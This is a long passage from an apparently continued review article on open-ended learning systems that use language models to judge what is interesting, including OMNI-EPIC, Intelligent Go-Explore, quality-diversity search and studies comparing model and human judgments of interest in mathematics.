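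Building on earlier agents also helped. Over 25 tasks and five repeats, agents that continued from an earlier network learned a median of 63.2 per cent of the tasks, against 36.8 per cent for agents trained from scratch for the same two million steps. The confidence intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Counting progress with ANNECS

Coverage measures how varied the tasks are, but not whether an agent can do any of them. To measure that, Faldor and colleagues adapted a measure from *Enhanced POET* (2020), an earlier system that invents obstacle courses together with agents that solve them. The measure, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It is based on the idea that a system has stopped producing meaningfully new challenges if existing agents can already solve everything it will generate in future.

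An environment adds one to ANNECS if it meets two conditions. It must be neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents that the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and the system must eventually solve it. OMNI-EPIC adds a third condition, that a language model finds the task interesting given the tasks already solved, and calls the result ANNECS-OMNI. After $t$ environments, the two counts are

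$$\text{ANNECS}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i\,s_i, \qquad \text{ANNECS-OMNI}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i\,s_i\,h_i$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if environment $i$ has a suitable difficulty, $s_i$ is 1 if the system solves it, and $h_i$ is 1 if the model labels it interesting. Each is 0 otherwise. Suppose a run creates ten environments. Two are too easy and three others are unsolved, so ANNECS is 5. If the model labels one of the remaining five uninteresting, ANNECS-OMNI is 4.

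A third condition is useful because ANNECS can keep rising while a learner gains no general ability. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) describes a learner that practises only on mazes. It may struggle with each new maze before solving it, so each one adds to the count. A judge that recognised new mazes as more of the same would stop the count from rising.

OMNI-EPIC restates the difficulty condition more loosely than *Enhanced POET* does, requiring that a task be neither too hard nor too easy for the agent to learn. This wording doesn't mention earlier agents, which matters because a task that some earlier agent could already solve should not count as progress.

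### A judge marking its own choices

OMNI-EPIC scored higher on ANNECS-OMNI than both reduced versions, over five runs each (p < 0.05). However, the metric's third condition depends on a model's judgment of whether the solved tasks are interesting. OMNI-EPIC already uses one model to propose interesting tasks and another to discard uninteresting ones before it trains agents on the rest. Faldor and colleagues don't name the model that makes the final judgment, so it may be the same one that discarded tasks earlier.

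The last question added little in their own results. OMNI-EPIC's curves for ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI are identical because the model found every learned task interesting. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign of the tasks' quality, but every task had already passed a very similar test, and a model that approved a task once will probably approve it again. Any systematic error in the model's judgment, such as mistaking a change of scenery for a new skill, will also affect the score.

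The circularity affects some measures more than others:

| Measure | How a model's output enters it | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | An embedding model places the tasks on the map | 3, without training |
| ANNECS | The generator writes the success code | 5, with training |
| ANNECS-OMNI | The generator writes the success code, and a model judges interest | 5, with training |

OMNI-EPIC also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a model's judgment of interestingness. This is the best evidence that the circularity doesn't explain the whole advantage. But ANNECS still depends on success code written by a model, and errors in that code may not affect all versions equally. Tasks with several stages, such as pushing a box, climbing it and jumping, are harder to check than reaching a platform, so a system that proposes more of them may record more false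 successes.

Cell coverage doesn't depend on the judge or, in the long runs, on the success code. But it can't distinguish a valuable task from a merely unusual one, and an existing task may land in a new cell if it is worded or coded differently.

Only the user study involved people, and they judged whether the robot had succeeded, not whether the tasks were interesting. The evaluation therefore doesn't test the central claim that the model's judgments of what is interesting match people's. A better study would show people a shuffled mix of tasks from all three versions, without revealing which version made each task, and ask which ones are worth learning.

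### Does it continue without stagnation?

Faldor and colleagues write that ANNECS-OMNI rose consistently for as long as they could afford to run the system, which "continuously creates meaningfully new and interesting tasks without stagnation". They call this a new high watermark for the field. Although they acknowledge the limit on cost, the runs are very short for a claim about avoiding stagnation. The documented run attempted 22 tasks, and the comparison with agents trained from scratch used 25.

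ANNECS also can never fall. It rises whenever an agent solves another acceptable task, so it will climb over two dozen tasks as long as the agents keep learning some of them. Stagnation would appear as a flattening curve, which can take a long time to develop. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) tracked Enhanced POET with two sizes of network, and with the larger one, ANNECS growth slowed only after about 13,000 iterations. An iteration there is a much smaller unit than a task in OMNI-EPIC, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone looking only at the early part of that curve would have missed the slowdown.

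The share of attempted tasks that OMNI-EPIC's agents learned fell as the runs went on, which may be an early sign of stalling. Faldor and colleagues attribute the fall to rising difficulty. They have some support, since agents trained from scratch on the same tasks fell further and further behind. Later tasks therefore seem to require skills from earlier ones. But the share would also fall before a stall if tasks were becoming too hard for the agents to learn. A longer run could distinguish between these explanations, but at an hour per task, 1,000 tasks would take about six weeks on the same hardware.

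Faldor and colleagues note that the generator could also get stuck alternating between kinds of task that the judge keeps rejecting, because it never sees the whole archive. They consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. Since every task has its own agent, even an endless rise in ANNECS would not mean that any single agent was becoming more capable. They leave training one generalist agent on all the tasks to future work.

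### Work since 2025

Later systems also use models to write the environments agents learn in. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent that evolves as it generates environments for embodied agents, and *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games written by language models. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses code generation to choose what an agent should practise. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses multimodal models to look at agents' behaviour, which is close to the visual checking that OMNI-EPIC had to abandon.

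Some work on language-model agents uses difficulty to guide the choice of tasks. In *GenEnv* (2025), a model generates whole tasks in response to an agent's recent performance and is rewarded in training when their difficulty falls within a target range. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the agent, the environment and the reward model together, adjusting tasks as the agent improves. It reports substantial gains in computer use, text-based household tasks and coding.

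Difficulty has an advantage over interest as a target because a program can estimate it from the agent's results. This gives the environment generator a score to improve on and makes its progress easier to verify. But a generator that aims only at difficulty can keep producing new arrangements of silverware, as long as each is hard enough. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes testing whether a learner can keep acquiring useful information from its environment that sustains further improvement. By that standard, solving many tasks would not be enough, and OMNI-EPIC would have to replace its separate agents with a single agent that keeps improving.

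## Which other searches run on a model's sense of interest?

OMNI's judge vetoes tasks on a list, and OMNI-EPIC's judge screens new tasks before an agent trains on them. Other researchers have used a model elsewhere in the loop, to propose candidates, choose which earlier discoveries the search returns to, decide what the archive stores, or place discoveries in a space where distance counts as novelty. The model's role determines how much harm a mistake does. A bad proposal wastes one round, while leaving a stepping stone out of the archive does the same lasting harm as a wrong veto in OMNI.

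### Go-Explore and its hand-written rules

Intelligent Go-Explore, which uses a model at several of these points, modifies *Go-Explore*, an older algorithm that had no language model. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) applied the original to video games in which an agent may have to perform hundreds of precise actions before it earns a point. Earlier agents got an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places, but they still tended to get stuck. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that an agent would leave an area half explored and never go back, because the way there was now familiar and earned no extra reward. Even an agent that tried to return might not arrive, because the random actions meant to help it explore could also take it off the route.

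Go-Explore keeps an archive of game situations, each with a saved copy of the game and the route that led there. In each round, it picks a situation, reloads the saved copy and takes random actions for up to 100 frames. It adds any new situations to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one. Reloading means that the agent can't forget how to return to a situation or fail on the way. A later phase trains a neural network to reproduce the best routes when the game includes random disturbances.

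Somebody still has to write rules for what counts as a new situation and which one to pick. The simplest rule shrinks each frame to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and treats frames with the same tiny picture as the same situation. With this rule, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier agents averaged around 11,500. Most of those agents faced random disturbances throughout training, so the comparison favors Go-Explore. The average rose to 666,474 when people used their knowledge of the game to write a rule based on the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held.

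The game's score is exact, but it didn't always reward what the researchers wanted. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level with the simple rule, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that lets a player collect gems forever. Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out those routes with hand-written code.

### Replacing the rules with GPT-4

Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, gave the rules' work to GPT-4, which makes three kinds of choice:

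- **Where to return.** GPT-4 reads a numbered list of the archived states and answers with the number of the most promising one.
- **What to do there.** It picks each action, after reading a list of the actions it has already tried from that state.
- **What to store.** It decides whether a new state is "interestingly new", which the prompt explains as novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. In larger games, the program can store everything first and ask GPT-4 what to delete.

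The program still returns to a state by reloading it, and the game still determines whether the agent has succeeded. Each game also has a fixed goal, and GPT-4's sense of interest only helps the agent reach it, so in that respect the system is less open-ended than OMNI-EPIC. The instruction to choose the "most promising" state is also vague. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, a 2025 paper that proposes a competing method, criticises the instruction as ill-defined. Its method instead has the model compare states with a global picture of the environment.

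Lu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In BabyAI, the grid of rooms that OMNI also used, the agent had 250 steps per task, which it took ten at a time. TextWorld is a set of text adventures, including one in which the agent finds a recipe, gathers the ingredients and cooks them.

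GPT-4 solved all 100 number puzzles within 150 operations and was on average 70.8 per cent faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. This test can measure only speed, because a puzzle has at most 1,152 sequences of operations and an exhaustive search always finds the answer. The TextWorld maze was harder, with 40 rooms and a hidden coin at least 20 moves away. Only Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin.

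Lu and colleagues also removed GPT-4 from each choice in turn. The table gives success rates in per cent, next to those of ReAct, an ordinary agent that has GPT-4 write out its reasoning before each action but keeps no archive:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, putting one object next to another | TextWorld, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state to return to | 96 | 48 | 76 |
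| Every new state stored | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| All three choices without GPT-4 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| ReAct | 82 | 48 | 56 |

GPT-4's choice of actions made the biggest difference, but picking a good action mostly takes an understanding of the game, so this is weak evidence about GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting. Its choices of which states to return to and which to store are better evidence. Each raised success by 16 to 36 percentage points in the two longer games. With only 25 runs per game, though, the confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap in all but one of these comparisons. In that one, on BabyAI, returning to random states cut success from 84 to 48 per cent, no better than having no archive at all.

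GPT-4's filter also kept the archive short enough to read. In BabyAI, the archive held about 26 states with the filter and about 204 without it.

The second-to-last row is the most surprising. On the number puzzles, removing the plain list of past actions hurt performance more than replacing all three of GPT-4's choices with random ones. Presumably, without the list, GPT-4 kept proposing the same few operations, whereas random choices varied.

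These results show only that GPT-4 helps when steps are scarce and nobody has written good rules, not that it beats good hand-written rules. Lu and colleagues tested a version of the original Go-Explore that preferred rarely visited states and acted at random, and it scored 38, 4 and 0 per cent. But the original algorithm relied on millions or billions of steps, not 250, and nobody had tuned its rules to these games.

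The system's success rate also depends on its prompt and its model. Removing a few hints from the prompt, such as a reminder not to repeat actions that have no effect, lowered success from 84 to 68 per cent in BabyAI and from 92 to 72 per cent in the cooking game. On the number puzzles, the system reached 98 per cent with Llama-3 400B and 86 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts, reached 80 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the result with Claude.

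### Rating and sorting texts

Short stories have no built-in measure of success, as games do, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge both how good a text is and which kind it belongs to. In one experiment, every story had to include a spy and a politician, and the archive was a grid with one axis from romance to horror and the other from happy to tragic endings. The program picked a stored story, had a language model write a similar one, and asked a second model yes-or-no questions about it. The probabilities of the second model's answers determined the story's quality score and its place in the grid. A new story entered the archive if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the story already there.

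Bradley and colleagues added up the best score in each cell and found that their method did significantly better than simpler ones, but the scores came from the same feedback model that guided the search. When people rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them, the advantage almost vanished. The same total, calculated from human ratings, was 0.772 for their method and 0.767 for prompting a model repeatedly with the same three examples. The raters gave the texts from plain prompting a higher average rating, 4.13 against 3.90. They were co-authors and colleagues, so the blind test was not independent.

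Human and model ratings of quality mostly agreed, but they agreed less on texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspected that the search had found phrasings that the model rated highly but people did not.

The model scores quality, but the designer still has to name the kinds of output to look for. A grid of genres won't lead the search to try a first-person narrator. Once the designer has named the kinds, a search may be unnecessary. In an experiment where GPT-4 wrote and rated poems, asking directly for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as the best version of the search.

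Newer systems have kept parts of this design. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) evolves the numerical inputs that steer a model instead of passages of text. Its own comparison on creative writing reports a total of 63.3, against 44.8 for the 2023 method. Its texts also shared fewer words with one another than the older method's did, and a program can count this without a model's judgment.

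*QD-Rec* (2026) applies the idea to recommendations and drops the grid. A language model reads a user's profile, a new entry and its nearest neighbours in the archive, and decides whether the entry is novel. Novel entries join the archive directly, while any other entry must beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison to replace it. A poor recommendation can therefore enter the archive without a quality check if the judge wrongly decides it is novel.

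### Looking for a model's weaknesses

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), by the same three researchers as Intelligent Go-Explore, applies this kind of search to language models themselves. One model invents tests for another, and in the main experiment GPT-4o played both parts. It read a random sample of the tests in the archive, proposed a new one as a Python program, and adjusted the difficulty after seeing how easily it could solve the test. It then compared the test with its nearest neighbours and discarded it unless it was "interestingly new".

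After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 tests, at a cost of about 10 cents each. Some revealed odd failures. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but left "dog" in place. About a fifth of new proposals still passed the filter at the end, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign that the search could still find new tests. This evidence would be weaker if the filter had been letting through variations on old tests.

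A program scored the tests that had a single correct answer, and GPT-4o marked the rest. People surveyed judged 92.2 per cent of the tests clear and valid. Their marks matched the automatic ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the automatic marking was somewhat too generous, and it agreed least with people on the tests they found very difficult. This is a problem for a method meant to find weaknesses, because the model is most likely to miss its own mistakes on the hardest tests.

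### Distance instead of a verdict

A model can also guide a search without judging what is interesting. Picture embeddings from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions, can replace the hand-picked descriptions in novelty search.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP in three ways. One search looked for simulated worlds that match a written description, and another for a collection of worlds that look as different from one another as possible. The third looked for single worlds that keep changing. If $z_T$ is CLIP's description of the picture at time $T$, the score of a world $\theta$ is

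$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\ \langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\right]$$

The inner product $\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle$ measures how alike two pictures are. For each picture, the program finds the most similar earlier one, then averages these similarities over time. A lower average is better. A world that freezes scores badly, and so does one that flickers between two patterns, because every picture soon has an exact match in the past. Random noise should score badly too, since CLIP probably places one screen of noise close to the next.

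Kumar and colleagues applied the score to all 262,144 worlds in a family made of square cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are, so 18 yes-or-no choices define a world. Conway's Game of Life, the most famous of these worlds, scored in the top 5 per cent. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the score, because about 13,000 worlds are in the top 5 per cent and nobody checked whether people would find the others interesting. When the researchers repeated the search for varied collections using raw pixels instead of CLIP, they judged the results clearly worse, but only by eye.

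In this system, people still choose the targets when searching for a particular scene. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead uses a model, Gemma-3, to propose increasingly complex targets as the simulation develops.

Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve to Inspire*, used CLIP distance to get varied pictures from a single prompt. Their system, WANDER, has GPT-4o-mini rewrite a prompt or combine two, following an instruction such as "Completely change the lighting". An image generator then makes a picture from the new prompt. If this picture is further from its nearest neighbours than the least novel picture in the pool is from its own, it replaces that picture.

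They measured variety with the Vendi score, $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. It estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. For example, four pictures score 2 if they form two pairs of identical pictures and the pairs have nothing in common. WANDER scored 3.60, and an image version of the method Bradley and colleagues used for texts scored 1.80.

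The Vendi score uses the same CLIP descriptions that the search was maximising, so it favours WANDER. WANDER also scored higher on LPIPS, a separate measure of visual difference between pictures, by 0.80 to 0.51. Without the instructions, the Vendi score fell to 2.61, but LPIPS was almost unchanged at 0.79. The instructions may therefore have changed the pictures' CLIP descriptions more than their appearance.

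WANDER's more varied pictures also strayed further from the original prompt, scoring 0.272 for closeness against 0.297 for the comparison method. About once in five runs, or once in 100 images, a picture lost the prompt's subject altogether. Inch and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for drift, since the distance measure doesn't reward staying on topic. Nobody outside the team rated the pictures.

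Inch and colleagues chose distance over a model's judgment because, in early tests, the vision-language models GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL put similar pictures in quite different cells of a grid and rated quality inconsistently. Both models were small, so stronger ones may not have these problems. Earle and colleagues have since rerun Picbreeder with leading vision-language models in place of its human visitors.

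### Who assessed the results

Intelligent Go-Explore has the strongest evidence because the games determine whether it succeeds. The other studies rely on computed measures, people's judgments or the researchers' own impressions. The two studies that surveyed people asked about quality, category, difficulty or correctness, but not whether the results were interesting.

| System | Date | Judge | What is scored exactly | What came out |
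|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality diversity through AI feedback, Bradley and colleagues | 2023 | A fine-tuned language model, and GPT-4 for poems | Nothing | Varied texts that blind readers rated about level with those from plain prompting |
| Intelligent Go-Explore, Lu and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4, and GPT-4o for images | Whether the agent solves the game | More games solved than by agents without an archive |
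| Search for artificial life, Kumar and colleagues | 2024 | CLIP, through distances | Nothing | New simulated lifeforms, which the researchers assessed by eye |
| Automated capability discovery, Lu and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o | Answers to tests with one correct answer | 1,330 tests, with a human survey of their validity and marking |
| WANDER, Inch and colleagues | 2025 | CLIP, through distances | Nothing | More varied pictures by two computed measures, with occasional drift |
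| Picbreeder with models as visitors, Earle and colleagues | 2026 | Leading vision-language models | Nothing | Novel images, of which the paper shows hand-picked examples |

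## Do language models find interesting what people find interesting?

The systems described so far were not tested for whether their judges find the same things interesting as people do. Researchers have compared language models' judgments with people's in mathematics, where problems and theorems are short and self-contained, and people have often already separated the important ones from the routine ones. Mishra and colleagues asked people and 12 language models to rate the same problems. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) instead tested how well a language model could identify theorems that mathematicians had singled out in their ordinary work.

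### Ratings of eighteen problems

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. They used 18 problems: eight from American school contests, a hand-written variant of each with, for example, larger numbers or one step fewer, and two controls, one hard and one trivial ("What is 28 + 13?"). Each person saw ten problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The instructions left the meaning of "interesting" up to them.

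The models came from five families and included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, DeepSeek R1 and three models from Mistral. They received nearly the same instructions as the people and answered 20 times for each problem.

For each problem, Mishra and colleagues averaged the people's ratings and each model's ratings. They then calculated $R^2$, the squared correlation between the human and model averages, which ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship). The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78, and the Mistral family scored highest.

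To measure how well people agree with one another, they repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and compared them. Agreement between the halves averaged 0.72. They treat this as the ceiling for any model, but a model can exceed it. Each half contains only about 15 people per problem, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. A model is compared with the average of all 30 or so raters, which is steadier, so it can score 0.78 without understanding people better than they understand one another. The ceiling is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87 that covers most of the range of the models' scores.

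The choice of problems may have made agreement easier. Almost everyone presumably finds 28 + 13 dull, and a judge that only rated this problem low would still correlate somewhat with people's ratings. Eight of the 18 problems are variants of another eight, so there are about ten distinct problems.

### The spread of opinion

A model can have a high $R^2$ and still rate problems quite differently from people. If it rated every problem exactly 20 points too high, its $R^2$ would not change. Its $R^2$ also wouldn't change if it gave the same rating 20 times to a problem people disagree about, as long as that rating matched people's average.

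Mishra and colleagues therefore also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 50 four times. Both averages are 50, but the model's ratings would have to move by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points to match the people's, so the distance is 20.

Two random halves of the human raters were 9.5 points apart on this measure. GPT-5 was 21.2 points away from people and o3 was 21.9, both more than twice the distance between the two human halves. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the closest at 12.4, and only its confidence interval overlapped the human one.

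Much of Mistral 7B's resemblance to people came from randomness in the sampling, which makes its result less impressive. The result comes from a temperature of 1.0, and at 0.3, where a model's answers vary less, the distance grew to 19.0. Twenty answers from one model differ by chance, whereas people may differ because they enjoy different things in a problem.

Pooling the answers of several models worked better. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of the 12 models. The best pool, the three Mistral models with o3, was 9.07 points from people, about as close as people are to one another. With thousands of pools and only 18 problems, the best pool could have won by chance, but when they chose pools on some problems and tested them on others, the distance was still 9.13. The best three pools all included o3, although o3 alone was the furthest from people. Presumably,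 models that make different errors cover different parts of the range of human answers. The worst pool was GPT-5 with o3, at 20.6.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that discovery systems use several models, but a search must still combine the models' ratings to decide which candidates to keep. Averaging the ratings would lose the disagreement that makes the group of models resemble people. A search could instead keep any candidate that at least one model rates highly. That would suit an archive for varied tastes, but it would also admit candidates that a single model rated highly by mistake. Mishra and colleagues tested neither rule.

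### Interest or difficulty?

The models also tended to rate a problem as interesting when they rated it as difficult. The $R^2$ between each model's interest and difficulty ratings was at least 0.9 for four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For people, it was 0.47.

| Rater | Distance from people's interest ratings | $R^2$ between own interest and difficulty ratings |
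|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (one half against the other) | 0.47 (average over individuals) |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 18.1 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking (reasoning) | 19.8 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 0.96 |

The gap between 0.9 and 0.47 probably overstates the difference between models and people. Mishra and colleagues calculated a separate $R^2$ for each person, from single ratings of ten problems, and then averaged them. They calculated each model's $R^2$ over all the problems, from 20 answers to each. A person's single rating includes some randomness, such as where the slider happened to stop, which lowers the correlation. For example, Mistral 7B's $R^2$ fell from 0.61 to 0.41 when the temperature rose from 0.3 to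 1.0. If Mishra and colleagues had first averaged people's ratings of each problem, the human figure might well have been higher.

Squaring also hides the direction of the relationship. Someone who enjoys hard problems and someone who finds them tedious can have the same $R^2$. The standard deviation across people was 0.32, so difficulty explained almost all of the variation in interest for some people and very little for others.

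Reasoning models differ little from the rest. Mistral 24B reached 0.87 and Mixtral 0.89, both above GPT-5. Most of these models, with or without a chain of thought, seem to rely on difficulty to judge interest more than a typical person does, but the data can't show how much more.

Difficulty may also explain why reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought about contest problems that they went on to rate as interesting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this length could serve as a proxy for interest. But the models also wrote longer chains about problems they rated as difficult, and the link with interest disappeared for harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

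A judge whose verdicts mostly reflect difficulty would add little to a search that already tracks difficulty. OMNI multiplies the judge's verdict by learning progress so that each supplies what the other lacks, but this judge's verdict would partly repeat what the agent's successes and failures already show. It would also wrongly reject an easy task that is a useful stepping stone. Models may also be poor at predicting what people find difficult. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) found in *How Hard is Math?* that measures taken from language models matched human difficulty scores poorly, even though those scores corresponded well to how people performed on the problems.

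### Reasons, and problems written by models

At the 2024 Olympiad, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 participants how important each of 11 qualities is in making a problem interesting, such as an elegant solution, a surprising result or a simple statement. They asked each model the same question 50 times. The participants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" on each quality, whereas most models gave only one or two different answers. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B resembled the participants. The other models matched them poorly, again largely because their answers varied too little.

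The participants also gave reasons for their ratings of particular Olympiad problems, most often a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. None of these makes a problem harder. Most of these problems had only one or two raters, so Mishra and colleagues couldn't compare people with models problem by problem.

In the last part of the study, three models were each told to write 30 interesting problems. Twelve of the 90 were invalid, for example because they had no correct answer, and all 12 came from Mistral 7B, the model whose ratings were closest to people's. Thirty new participants then rated 24 of the valid problems without knowing that models had written them. Average interest was 59.4 for Mistral 7B, 62.5 for o3 and 62.8 for Qwen 235B Thinking, and the differences were not significant. These averages show that models can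 write problems people enjoy, but not whether they write them as well as people do, because the participants saw no human-written problems for comparison.

The models were much worse at predicting people's ratings of generated problems than their ratings of human-written ones. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 with people, which is an $R^2$ of about 0.11 and not significantly different from zero. On human-written problems, even the weakest model reached 0.48. Doing well on human-written problems did not predict doing well on generated ones.

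This is the study's most worrying result for open-ended search, where the judge mostly sees model-generated candidates. Mishra and colleagues suggest that models write a different type of problem from people, and the human-written and generated problems form separate clusters in a map of their embeddings. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the generated problems were closer in quality, which makes them harder for judges to rank. Every one was meant to be interesting and had passed a check, so none was as easy to dismiss as 28 + 13. But a search has the same difficulty whenever its generator avoids obviously bad candidates.

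### What mathematicians single out

People who rate contest problems on a website may not value what mathematicians value. One of the best-liked generated problems, rated 75.3, was a routine exercise in solving simultaneous equations and finding a remainder. Gangloff's yardstick comes from working mathematicians and is much larger. It uses Mathlib, the main library for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathlib contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems, and its contributors have singled some of them out in three ways:

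- **Main results.** The documentation of a file lists its most important theorems, 3,205 in all.
- **Curated lists.** Mathlib links theorems to four lists, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named results.** The documentation calls 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The three groups hardly overlap, so Gangloff tests each separately.

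Gangloff measures success by AUROC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one that they did not. If a file has two main results and three other theorems, there are six pairs of one main result and one other theorem, and a ranking that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Gangloff compares theorems only within the same area of mathematics, so a ranking can't raise its score by favoring areas that have more main results.

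The study compares two ways of ranking theorems. One uses 15 features that a program can compute as soon as a theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the number of areas the proof draws on, and the number of layers of earlier results beneath the theorem. Language models supply a few features, such as how surprising the statement's wording is. For each group, Gangloff fits a weight for each feature on some files and tests the weights on others.

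The other is a language model, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024. Gangloff hid each theorem's name and asked the model to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the theorem, using a digit from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark theorem). The score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
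|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use them | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| 32B judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features beat the judge in every column, but they had two advantages. Gangloff fitted their weights to the same kind of selection that the test measures, while the judge had no such training. The features also describe the proof, which was not in the judge's input. When Gangloff added the proofs to the judge's input on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, the judge roughly tied with the features on main results and named results and scored higher on curated lists, 0.820 to 0.775.

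In a search, though, the judge may have to assess a conjecture that nobody has proved. When Gangloff kept only the features of the statement, they scored 0.674 on main results (well below the judge), 0.800 on curated lists (slightly below it) and 0.793 on named results (above it). The judge therefore becomes more useful as a search moves further from finished proofs. The pattern was similar in research papers written in ordinary prose. Using about 20,000 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tested how well each method predicted which results the authors chose to state in the introduction. The features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than chance, and the judge scored 0.669. Outside mathematics, Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o scored similarly, about 0.67, at predicting which research ideas experts would rate as interesting.

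Even 0.78 would be a modest score for a filter, because interesting theorems are rare. Only about 14 in every 1,000 Mathlib theorems are main results. At 0.783, the average main result ranks below about 22 per cent of the other theorems, or more than 200 in every 1,000. An archive that kept only the top 50 of each 1,000 would miss most of the main results. Some of those 200 may deserve their high rank, since a theorem can be interesting without being listed as a main result, but the study provides no way to identify them.

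### Agreement between communities

People's ratings of the contest problems varied a lot, but Gangloff finds that interest in mathematics is largely shared. A single set of weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the above-chance signal for each of the three groups. These weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on many layers of earlier results and draw on several areas. Giving each area of mathematics its own weights did not improve the predictions. The shared weights also partly carried over to the libraries of two other proof assistants, which have different communities and logics.

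The two findings are compatible because Gangloff mostly measures the choices of communities, in which individual tastes largely cancel out. The preferences of the 500 individual authors Gangloff examined differed from the average in stable ways, but only slightly. The ratings of contest problems came from individuals who had thought for a minute or more and had no shared purpose, such as documenting a file. A judge that predicts a community's choices well may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular user will like.

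Selection is also an imperfect measure of interest. Teachers put a theorem on a curriculum partly because it is easy to prove in class, and theorems by well-known authors are more likely to be named. Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to come from any one of them. That is reasonable, but all three groups reflect the choices of people who build formal libraries, and much of what they had formalized was classical mathematics. The study is a single-author preprint, and Gangloff used AI tools for parts of the experiments and writing. The data and protocols are public, so others can check the results. The judges are models from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

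### Why the judge does well on curated lists

The judge's lead over the features was about the same on every curated list. Gangloff reasons that if the lead came from memorized famous statements, it would be largest on lists of landmark theorems and smaller on the undergraduate curriculum. The judge would also do especially well on named results, which are famous almost by definition, but it trailed the features there. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. No feature of a theorem can contain this information, because it is about the mathematical community.

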